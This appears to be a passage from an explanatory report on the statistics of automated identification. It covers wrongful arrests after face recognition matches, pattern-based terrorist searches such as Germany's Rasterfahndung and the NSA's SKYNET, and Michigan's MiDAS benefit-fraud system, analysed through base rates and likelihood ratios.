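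According to the complaint, there are more than 8,000 FACES searches a month, or about 96,000 a year. Those searches involve 3.7 trillion comparisons. Even if only 1 comparison in a billion gave a false match, there would be about 3,700 false matches a year.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon is a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. His lawyers allege the following in their June complaint and in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which they filed in July. They quote police records for some of the allegations.

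Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother. The restaurant was in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. The next day a police officer viewed the security footage and, the lawyers believe, photographed the computer screen with his phone. In the pictures, the man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned to one side. Brenda Wilson, the restaurant's manager, told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer she had seen several times.

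O'Connell sent the pictures to neighbouring police forces. On 15 December James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied with the result of a face recognition search. O'Connell's notes describe it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe that Walters did not tell him how many other candidates the search had returned or how highly they had scored. (The June complaint identified the system as FACES, but the amended version does not name the system.)

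O'Connell called Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing its exit on the highway, and that he had a distinctive scar from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

In January another officer showed Wilson six photographs, including Dillon's. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. O'Connell also asked for a search of licence plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident and the days before and after. The cameras had not recorded either vehicle anywhere in the county.

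The case file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July 2024, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant. He cited the 93 percent match and Wilson's choice, but allegedly left out Dillon's denial, the distance to his home, the licence plate search, and Wilson's statement that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out.

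Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. Dillon had sent them text messages indicating that he had worked as normal on the day of the crime, according to *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* in the trade publication Biometric Update.

### Why the line-up added so little

To make a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among fillers, which are pictures of people they know to be innocent, chosen to resemble the suspect. This is reasonable when a licence plate or a tip led police to the suspect, because if he is innocent, he should look no more like the offender than the fillers do. But when a face search picks out an innocent person, it does so because he looks like the offender. He therefore looks more like the offender than the fillers do, since they were chosen only for their resemblance to him.

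Suppose that a witness always picks someone, and picks the real offender 80 percent of the time when his photograph is there. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the offender than the five fillers do, the witness has a 1 in 6 chance of picking him. The likelihood ratio of a pick is then 0.8 ÷ (1/6), or 4.8. An innocent suspect found by a face search might be a look-alike whom the witness would pick 60 percent of the time, which lowers the ratio to 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.3. If a suspect had a 10 percent chance of being the offender before the line-up, being picked would raise it to 35 percent in the first case but only 13 percent in the second.

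Dillon's lawyers go further and argue that Wilson's choice only repeated the computer's error. That would be strictly true only if a witness remembered nothing beyond what the probe image shows. Some witnesses remember more, such as a scar or how the face looked from another angle, and a witness who rejects the candidate gives police good reason to doubt the match. Police could also make a mistaken identification less likely by choosing fillers who resemble the probe image as closely as the suspect does.

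Wilson's identification was also weak because she had been busy with her work when the man spoke to the girl. She said he was a regular customer. If she was right about that and the man was Dillon, he had been travelling 300 miles to eat at the same McDonald's. This is so improbable that her account was a reason to look for somebody local.

The licence plate search was independent of the face match, because a man's resemblance to an offender does not affect where his car has been. But it was fairly weak evidence, since cameras miss cars and people sometimes travel in someone else's car. If the cameras would have recorded a visiting car half the time, finding nothing would roughly halve the odds that Dillon had been there. The restaurant's records may have been better evidence. Dillon's lawyers believe that the man in the footage had ordered online or through an app, so the records could have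 identified him. They also believe that the police never asked for the records.

### Reno, Louisiana and Maryland

In September 2023 the face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. The software reportedly rated the match 100 percent certain. Killinger was carrying a driver's licence with his own photograph and a name different from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* recounts that the officer, Richard Jager, suspected him of conspiring with someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles and arrested him for trespassing. FBI officials had reasoned the same way when they decided that Mayfield must have travelled on false documents.

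Jager's sergeant had told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Fingerprints were a good independent test, but Killinger, who was innocent, spent several hours in handcuffs first. Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened.

A casino's system compares every visitor with every banned person, so it has many chances to make a mistake. If 10,000 visitors a day passed its cameras and the casino had banned 1,000 people, the system would make 10 million comparisons a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 100 million per comparison would produce a false alert about every ten days. If banned people hardly ever came back, most of the alerts would be false.

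In November 2022 police near Atlanta arrested Randal Quran Reid for stealing designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A detective in Jefferson Parish had found him by searching with Clearview AI, a commercial face recognition service. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error leads to $200K*, the detective's affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention the software. A detective in Baton Rouge then used the same identification to obtain a second warrant, so warrants from two separate police forces rested on one match. Reid spent six days in jail, and the sheriff's office later paid him $200,000 without admitting fault.

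Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after a match that had passed through even more people led police to arrest her. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, write that a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from face recognition software, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked similar, and did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland.

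A detective who compares the photographs faces the same problem as a witness at a line-up, because the computer has already chosen a face that looks similar to the culprit's. Training may not solve this problem. Dillon's lawyers cite an average error rate of about 30 percent for professional face examiners in simulated searches. The lawyers do not say how many of these errors were false matches and how many were missed matches, but if examiners accepted 30 percent of look-alikes, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of at most 3.3.

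### Probable cause

*Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective, who denies wrongdoing. American police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed a crime. In November 2026 Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" is not enough, and refused to dismiss the suit. He also saw good reason to think that the detective would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how Osorio was identified.

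This ruling leaves open what counts as corroboration. In Detroit, the victim of a carjacking picked Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, from a line-up that police had assembled after a face search. The ACLU (2024) argued in her case that such an identification is inherently suggestive. A federal judge dismissed Woodruff's suit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). Her lawyer planned to appeal.

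If courts accept a line-up of this kind as corroboration, police can meet Meredith's requirement without finding any independent evidence. Detroit's police department and the state of Indiana have addressed this by prohibiting arrests based only on a face search and a line-up.

The judge in Killinger's case ruled that Jager had qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued personally, but let Killinger add the city as a defendant, as Our Town Reno reports in *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*. The city's liability for the arrest now depends on how it trained its officers, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

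### The case for face searches

Supporters of face recognition say it is meant to produce leads, and that wrongful arrests happen when police treat a lead as proof. Many police leaders agree. The sheriff of Jacksonville said that if anyone offered a face match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The written policies in Jacksonville Beach and Florence also described matches as leads.

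A lead can be very useful even when it is probably wrong. In the last row of the table, a person who scores 93 percent has only a 1 percent chance of being the offender, but before the search, each person in the gallery had a chance of only about 1 in 77 million. The search has narrowed 38.5 million people to about 39, few enough for police to check. If phone records or DNA then pointed to one of them, and that evidence were 1,000 times more probable for the offender than for an innocent person, that person's chance of being the offender would rise from 1 percent to 91 percent.

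Searches also help to find the right people. After ten detainees escaped from a New Orleans jail, face recognition on a privately run camera network identified one of them, and police recaptured him.

The algorithms have also become much more accurate over the past decade. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests them, has found that most make more errors with some demographic groups than with others. Critics link this to the fact that most people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, though Dillon and Killinger are white. But Biometric Update reports that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups in the latest tests. Better algorithms should mean fewer false matches, although no algorithm can find an offender who is not in the gallery.

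The cases give some support to the view that the police were at fault. Yu and Wessler mention that Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for the DNA and fingerprint results, which would have pointed to someone else. If the officers had treated these matches as leads, they would have found good reasons to drop them.

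But telling officers that a match is only a lead does little good unless they know how to test the match. Jacksonville Beach's policy required "the agency's own identity determination" but did not define it. Dillon's lawyers point out that an officer could reasonably have thought a line-up was enough. A better policy would require evidence that does not depend on what the suspect looks like.

### What the count of 15 can show

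The ACLU's list of 15 is a minimum. It does not include Osorio, so the number had reached at least 16 by November 2026. Cases can take years to come to light. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin two months later, and his case became public only in January 2025. An affidavit like the one in Reid's case can hide the search even from the person arrested because of it. The list also leaves out innocent people who pleaded guilty or could not prove an alibi.

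Nobody has counted all the searches, so how often they lead to wrongful arrests is unknown. FACES alone runs about 96,000 a year, which is 6,400 for each of the 15 known wrongful arrests. Those arrests came from several systems over about seven years, so the known cases are far rarer than one in 6,400 searches.

It would be a form of the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude that someone arrested after a face search has less than a 1 in 6,400 chance of being innocent, because most searches may lead to no arrest. The right comparison is between the innocent people arrested after a match and everyone arrested after a match.

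| Arrests after a face match | Share wrongful, if the 15 are the only ones | Share wrongful, if 1 in 20 comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.15% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.015% | 0.3% |

The 15 cases are consistent with every row of this table. To find out which row is closest to the truth, police forces would have to record how many arrests follow a match and how many of the people arrested turn out to be innocent. Jager said he alone had made possibly hundreds of arrests based on casino matches.

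The ACLU also reports that in more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. So a line-up can seem to confirm a false match, but these cases don't show that it usually does. If a witness rejects a look-alike, the police may well drop him as a suspect, and he then never appears on a list of wrongful arrests.

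## Can searches of communications and travel records pick out terrorists?

A face search starts with a picture of somebody who was at the scene of a crime. Intelligence agencies trying to prevent an attack may have no such evidence, so some have searched phone, travel and population records for people who live or behave as the agencies think a terrorist would.

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argue that searching communications and travel records for patterns does not work as a way to pick out terrorists. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They contrast these pattern-based searches with subject-based searches, in which investigators start from a known suspect and follow his links to other people.

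### Following links from a suspect

Jonas and Harper's example of a subject-based search is one the FBI could have run before the attacks of 11 September 2001. By late August, American officials knew that two associates of al-Qaeda, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had entered the United States. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. He had booked a plane ticket using the same address and credit card as another hijacker, and two more hijackers shared an address with him. Jonas and Harper admit that this is easy to say in hindsight. But investigators did not need to find all 19 hijackers, since detaining the right few might have disrupted the plot.

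Tracing a terrorist's contacts works better than searching the whole population because plotters make up a larger share of the contacts. The table compares three groups using a test that flags 99 percent of plotters and 1 percent of innocent people. The numbers of plotters in the first two rows are invented, and the last row uses the 19 hijackers and a population of 300 million.

| People searched | Plotters among them | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are plotters |
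|---|---|---|---|
| A suspect's 100 contacts | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 contacts of those contacts | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Everyone in the United States | 19 | 3 million | 0.0006% |

The second row shows that link-following loses its advantage as the chain gets longer. It can also pick out people who are in contact with a terrorist for innocent reasons, such as his lawyer, his relatives or a journalist who interviews him. Once investigators have picked someone out because of such a contact, they cannot count the contact again as evidence that he is a plotter.

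### Too few attacks to learn from

The 3 million innocent people in the last row are the best-known part of the case against pattern-based searches. Jonas and Harper take the number from the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, who assumed that a system would be 99 percent accurate. Nobody measured that accuracy, and an agency can set a much stricter threshold if it is willing to miss more terrorists. At a false positive rate of 1 in a million, the same search would flag about 300 innocent people.

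To achieve such a rate and still find terrorists, a search would have to distinguish them well from everyone else. Jonas and Harper's other argument, that there are too few examples to learn how to do this, is therefore more important. Companies that look for credit card fraud have thousands of known examples a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is planned and carried out differently. Searching for any unusual behaviour instead would mostly pick out harmless people, and terrorists could avoid notice by behaving normally.

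Prediction is often poor even with plenty of data. Jonas and Harper report that when retailers use data mining to choose who receives advertisements, usually only a few percent of recipients respond. Retailers do not mind, because a wasted advertisement costs them about a dollar.

One search partly succeeded. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, used its computers to look for Muslims in America with certain other characteristics. He eventually produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, which included five of the hijackers who had died in the attacks.

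Jonas and Harper's stronger objection to the list is that Asher made it after the attacks, when everyone knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated. A search that finds the people it was designed around may not find the next group. Their other objection, that more than 99 percent of the people on the list were innocent, is weak. If investigators had had the list in August, 1 person in 240 on it would have been a hijacker, compared with about 1 in 16 million in the whole country, and checking 1,200 people would have been well worth the trouble.

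The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) expects even well-managed programmes to produce significant rates of false positives, especially if they are highly automated. It adds that each of these mistakes can invade an innocent person's privacy, because most of the data concern ordinary law-abiding people.

### The German search for sleepers

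Several of the September 11 attackers had lived in Germany. In the months after the attacks, German police looked for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until it is time to act. They used *Rasterfahndung*, a method that compares the records of a large population with a fixed list of characteristics. They had developed it in the 1970s to find left-wing terrorists.

Haverkamp (2009), in *Präventive Rasterfahndung*, lists the characteristics in the profile that police drew from what they knew of the hijackers. A sleeper would be a Muslim aged 18 to 40, a student or former student, and a legal resident with an address in Germany. He would have no children and no police record, and would support himself with irregular payments that were hard to trace.

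According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), police in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia received about 5.2 million records of men born between 1960 and 1983 from universities, registration offices and the national register of foreigners. Of these, 11,004 fitted the profile. The German states together sent about 32,000 records to the federal police, who compared them with lists of people such as pilots and workers with security clearance under nuclear law. The whole German search covered 8.3 million people, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative (2009).

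Haverkamp reports that collecting, comparing and evaluating the data took 20 months. The search did not identify any sleepers, and prosecutors did not charge anybody based on its results.

The search may have missed the sleepers, or there may have been none to find. Some evidence suggests that it would have missed them. The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly Resolution 60/251*, a 2007 report by the special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, notes that several prominent terrorism suspects of the period did not fit the German profile. German police did detect a few alleged Islamist terrorists, but through traditional intelligence work.

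Suppose, however, that Germany had ten sleepers and that all of them fitted the profile. About 1 in 3,200 of the people on the list would then have been a sleeper, compared with 1 in 830,000 of the people searched. Sleepers would have been about 260 times as common on the list, but officers would still have had 32,000 people to check. At one working day each, that would take one officer about 145 years.

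It is also unclear what such a check could have found. As the court observed, a sleeper behaves in a conformist and inconspicuous way. If a detective visits a student and learns that he attends lectures and pays his rent, that finding is about as likely for a sleeper as for an innocent student. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it can neither clear the innocent students nor expose the sleeper. A hidden weapon or a message to al-Qaeda would be much better evidence, but searching 32,000 homes for them would be a far more serious intrusion.

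### What the German court decided

A Moroccan student at the University of Duisburg challenged the search, and in 2006 the court ruled in his favour. It upheld the state's police law but said the police could use this kind of search only if there was a specific danger, for example if facts showed that someone was preparing an attack. The general threat of terrorism after September 2001 was not enough. The court gave weight to the number of innocent people affected and the risk that a search aimed at foreign Muslims would stigmatise them.

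The judges accepted that a search method can suit its purpose even if it affects a great many people and produces useful intelligence in comparatively few cases. Haverkamp observes that the court did not examine this point closely, although earlier critics had argued that the method was unsuitable because it had hardly ever succeeded.

The court imposed its requirement to protect rights, but the requirement also makes a search more likely to be accurate. If the police learn that somebody at a certain university is planning to attack a certain airport, they know there is someone to find, and they can search fewer people using better criteria than religion and age.

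Evelyn Haas, the dissenting judge, thought the intrusion was slight, because the police deleted most records automatically and the rest contained mostly what neighbours could have found out. She also objected that a search taking 20 months would probably come too late once a specific danger had arisen. This objection is serious for a search as broad as the German one, but weaker for a narrow search, which a specific warning makes possible.

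### SKYNET

Phone records might reveal more about who is a terrorist than age and religion do. In May 2015 The Intercept (2015) published *SKYNET* (2012), a secret presentation from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The presentation describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders by searching the records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan.

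The analysts knew of seven phones that couriers used, and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. They deliberately did not follow calls from the known couriers, so the search relied only on patterns. For each phone they calculated 80 features of its use and movements. Couriers, for instance, travelled more often than most people.

To test a method, they set aside one of the seven couriers' phones, trained the program on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the one set aside. They repeated this for each phone. For comparison, they scored 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed all belonged to innocent people. They reported the false positive rate at a threshold that would miss half the couriers.

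A simple program measured how closely each phone resembled the average courier's. Even its better version flagged 20 percent of the random phones, equivalent to 11 million across Pakistan. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, flagged only 0.18 percent. The analysts then added more phones to the training data by searching NSA reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile phones with interesting travel patterns. This lowered the rate to 0.008 percent.

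Both rates are small, but 0.18 percent of 55 million is 99,000, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* pointed out. The table shows what the two rates imply for different numbers of couriers, assuming the program finds half of them.

| | Trained on known couriers | Trained on more phones |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| Innocent phones flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 |
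| Share of flagged phones that are couriers', if there are 100 couriers | 0.05% | 1% |
| The same, if there are 1,000 couriers | 0.5% | 10% |

These numbers are uncertain because they are based on few cases. Half of seven couriers is three or four people, and if a program finds four out of seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent. The false positive rate of 0.008 percent is based on only eight of the 100,000 phones.

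The seven couriers may also have been unusually similar to one another, since they all worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Holding back one phone at a time tests only whether the program can recognise a new courier who resembles the other six. A courier in a different part of the country, or one who changed phones more carefully, might look quite different in the data.

### Were the analysts on the right track?

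In another test, the analysts scored all 55 million phones and counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring ones the NSA was already monitoring for other reasons. A random 500 would have included 0.64 such phones on average. The random forest's top 500 included 21, about 33 times as many, and the analysts concluded that they were on the right track.

Some of this success may be circular. The phones that the analysts took from NSA reports were the kind that the agency was likely to be monitoring. If the analysts left those phones in the population that the program scored, phones used to train the program would have counted as successes. Nothing in the slides indicates that the analysts removed them. When they trained the program on the seven known phones alone, the top 500 included only five monitored phones.

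Five is still about eight times as many as chance would produce, so the scores probably did contain real information. But a monitored phone does not necessarily belong to a courier. The expected number of 0.64 in 500 implies that the NSA was monitoring about 70,000 phones in this population, presumably for many reasons. Even in the better result, the agency was not monitoring 479 of the top 500 phones. Some of their owners may have been undiscovered couriers, but the test could not distinguish them from false positives.

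One slide names Ahmad Zaidan as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It describes him as a member of al-Qaeda who works for Al Jazeera. According to The Intercept, Zaidan was the network's longtime Islamabad bureau chief. He had spent his career reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and had interviewed Osama bin Laden.

A reporter with those contacts could easily have travelled and used his phone much as a courier did. If so, the program had found a close non-match, as the FBI's computer did when it found Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint. The slide also gave Zaidan's number on a terrorist watch list. But if officials put him on the list because he travelled to meet al-Qaeda's leaders, his listing was not independent confirmation of the program's result, since both were based on the same facts about his job.

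### From a score to a strike

In 2016 an article in the technology magazine Ars Technica carried the headline *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. It connected the slides with American drone strikes in Pakistan and with a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata". (Metadata are records of when, where and to whom someone makes a call, without what they say.)

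If the military had attacked people on their scores alone, nearly all of the victims would probably have been innocent. With 100 couriers in Pakistan and the lower false positive rate, about 99 of every 100 people above the threshold would have had nothing to do with al-Qaeda. But the slides describe an experiment, and nothing published shows that its scores alone led to any strike. According to *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, an article on the legal website Just Security, it is much more likely that such analysis was one of several sources that analysts and commanders used.

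Zaidan sued the American government, alleging that it had put him on a list of people to kill. Courthouse News reports that the judge, Rosemary Collyer, dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had not alleged any facts that linked SKYNET to such a list. She called his conclusion "mere speculation presented as a fact". Her ruling concerned what Zaidan could allege without access to the secret records that would have settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains that he had to allege enough facts to suggest that he was on the list.

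Using several sources protects innocent people only if the sources are independent. Suppose an analyst sees a high courier score, a map of the same phone's journeys, and a report that its owner visits towns where militants live. All three describe the same travel pattern, and Zaidan might have fitted them all. An informant who had never heard of the score and had seen the man deliver a letter would add much more evidence.

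### European passenger records

Under a directive of 2016, airlines send European police units the booking records of people who fly into or out of the European Union. The units' computers compare the records with lists of wanted people, which is a search for known subjects, and with sets of criteria for terrorism and serious crime, which is a search for a pattern. An official must review each match before the police act on it. (The United States has a comparable programme, the Automated Targeting System, which Harper (2006), in *Data Mining Doesn’t Catch Terrorists*, discusses as an apparent case of data mining.)

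In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a challenge by a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains (case C-817/19). According to the judgment, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 rejected at least five out of every six people whom automated searches had identified.

So the positive predictive value was at most about 17 percent, and it was lower if some of the people who passed the review were innocent too. That is far too low to treat a match as proof, but it is much higher than the SKYNET rates imply for any likely number of couriers. One reason may be that the figure combines matches to wanted people's names with matches to suspicious travel patterns. A traveller whose name matches a wanted person's is much more likely to be a target than one who only books a suspicious route.

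The review is also more likely to catch a mistaken name match than a mistaken pattern match. If a common name has produced the match, an official can compare the date of birth or passport number, which the computer may not have had. But when a passenger matches a pattern of bookings, an official who looks at the same bookings will see the same pattern. The rejection rate does not show how many mistaken pattern matches officials failed to reject.

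The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It barred systems that learn and change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because a reviewer might be unable to tell why such a system had flagged someone. It required the criteria to include evidence in a passenger's favour as well as evidence against him. It also ruled that countries could not collect records from every flight within the EU unless they faced a genuine terrorist threat.

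The rejection rate dates from before these limits, so it may not describe searches in 2026. An EU regulation published in January 2025 should also reduce mistaken identities, because it requires airlines to send details from passengers' travel documents, which are more reliable than the names people type when they book. It will do less to prevent false matches with suspicious travel patterns, because an innocent journey can fit such a pattern even when the passenger's details are correct.

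### When a mostly wrong list is useful

Supporters can defend such searches without showing that most flags are right. Taipale (2007), a policy researcher, defended the need for predictive tools in counterterrorism when he testified before the US Senate's Judiciary Committee a month after Jonas and Harper's paper appeared. He thought that technical controls, such as tamper-proof records of who had used the data, could bring the tools under familiar forms of oversight. Such records would help to expose misuse, but they would not make a false match less likely.

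British agencies made a fuller case to David Anderson, then the country's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. In 2016 he reviewed their "bulk powers", which let them collect data about large numbers of people, most of whom are not suspects. He had access to secret material and examined about 60 case studies. He concluded that the agencies had a proven operational case for three of the four powers and a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, bulk hacking.

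Anderson's review is good evidence that large collections of data help investigators. If an agency knows only that an unidentified plotter used a phone in two places, searching bulk data can reduce millions of possible people to a handful. But this search starts from a fact about a particular plotter, so it is more like a database search with a trace than like the German profile. The review therefore gives less support to searches for people who merely behave as terrorists might.

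Still, the argument about narrowing a field applies to those searches too. Suppose that Pakistan had 100 couriers and that SKYNET's scores picked out 50 of them along with 4,400 innocent people. If analysts then used a second test that picked out 80 percent of those couriers but only 1 in 1,000 of the innocent people, 40 couriers and about four innocent people would remain. The share of couriers on the list would rise from about 1 percent to about 90 percent.

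The second test works only if it is independent of the first. If it were another look at the owners' journeys and half of the innocent people matched again, 40 couriers would remain among 2,200 innocent people. The test also has to take little staff time, because the agency must apply it thousands of times and could assign the same staff to better leads. And it should do little harm. Quietly comparing a list with existing records may be tolerable, but arresting everybody on it would not be. Even a secret check does some harm, since the agency must look more closely into the lives of thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

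A mostly wrong list is much more dangerous when the people who receive it do not know how it was made. An official who sees Zaidan's name on a watch list may assume that somebody had a good reason to put it there. If he then treats a high courier score as corroboration, he will be using prior odds that suit a real suspect, although the odds before the search may have been one in several hundred thousand.

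At the threshold that the NSA analysts reported, the search would also miss half of the couriers, so not being flagged is weak evidence that someone is not a courier. An agency that moved staff from ordinary intelligence work to checking the list could find fewer terrorists, even if the search did much better than chance.

An example from the UN report shows how much the quality of the follow-up matters. In the late 1990s, the US Customs Service stopped using a profile that included ethnicity and gender to choose whom to search for drugs, and told its officers to rely on behaviour and intelligence instead. The proportion of searches that found drugs rose by more than 300 percent. Customs officers search many people and quickly find out whether they were right, so they have plenty of examples to learn from about what smugglers do.

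British police stopped 8,120 pedestrians under one counterterrorism power in 2003–04. The stops led to five arrests in connection with terrorism, a rate of 0.06 percent. A street stop takes only minutes, but it can rarely establish whether someone is planning an attack.

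## What happens when agencies and companies search payments, messages and location records for offences?

When an intelligence agency's search flags thousands of people, somebody has to decide which of them to investigate. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency automated much of that work with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency used it to search for signs of benefit fraud, decide who was guilty and begin collecting penalties, often before anybody had read the file. The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

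### How a mismatch became fraud

MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had reported and what claimants had told the agency. Judge David Lawson's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what happened next. The computer sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14. If no answer came in time, the agency's rules required a finding that the claimant had deliberately misled it. The program could not judge intent, and certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was not deliberate.

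The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency took her tax refunds and part of her wages.

A mismatch could arise without any fraud. Some employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to spread earnings evenly over the period they covered if the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight weeks. Spreading the money evenly gives $500 a week, so she seems to have hidden $500 in each of those eight weeks. Anyone who lost a job mid-quarter could have the same kind of mismatch.

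### When nobody answers

The agency treated silence as confirmation of fraud, but people had many innocent reasons not to reply. The questionnaire did not warn that silence would lead to a fraud finding, although CSG had suggested redesigning the form so that people would not think it was voluntary. According to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the claimants also alleged that the system sometimes failed to send questionnaires or posted them to online accounts that nobody used any more. MiDAS checked claims going back six years, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped dealing with the agency.

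Patti Jo Cahoo drew benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case after a former employer said she had left her job voluntarily, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. Cahoo admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails and neglected its letters because she was no longer claiming. A year later the agency found her guilty of fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Kristen Mendyk had moved house, and her questionnaire went to the old address. The agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong earnings but said it was a mistake. (She later signed a settlement admitting fraud, while in bankruptcy proceedings.)

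Suppose that 15 of every 100 mismatches are fraud, that 80 percent of fraudsters ignore the questionnaire, and that 60 percent of the others never see it or don't answer. Then 12 fraudsters and 51 other people don't reply. A missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3, so it raises the probability of fraud from 15 to 19 percent, but the agency's rule treated that probability as 100 percent.

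Silence was not independent evidence either. By searching old claims, the agency selected people who were less likely to receive or read its messages, so the innocent people among them were more likely to stay silent.

Replying did not always help. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time through its website, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it read the information he had sent, concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and declared its findings void, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

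### How many fraud findings were wrong?

The fullest count is in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff reviewed every fraud penalty from the MiDAS period that the claimant had not appealed.

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
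| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Some news reports give higher figures. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 percent of findings were wrong, but that figure comes from a review of only some of the cases. FOX 17 (2016), citing a state audit, reported that judges had upheld only 8 percent of the agency's findings of misrepresentation. That figure covers only cases that reached a judge, and people with a good defence are probably more likely to appeal.

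The agency reversed 85 percent of the computer-only fraud findings, but it said that in most of those cases the claimant had been overpaid and had not meant to cheat. If the cases it upheld were overpayments too, at least 65 percent of the 62,784 cases involved a real overpayment. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. The agency would often have been justified in asking for the money back, but usually not in imposing a penalty of up to four times the sum.

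Cases that an investigator saw were reversed less often, which suggests that human review helped, but investigators may have received a different kind of case. CSG had recommended that an examiner review each of the computer's decisions. However, Lawson notes that staff who decided cases used the same rules as the computer, including the rule about silence, so their review was not independent.

### Refunds and lawsuits

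The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A settlement in one federal case had already required Michigan to suspend collection and review its findings. The state later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified.

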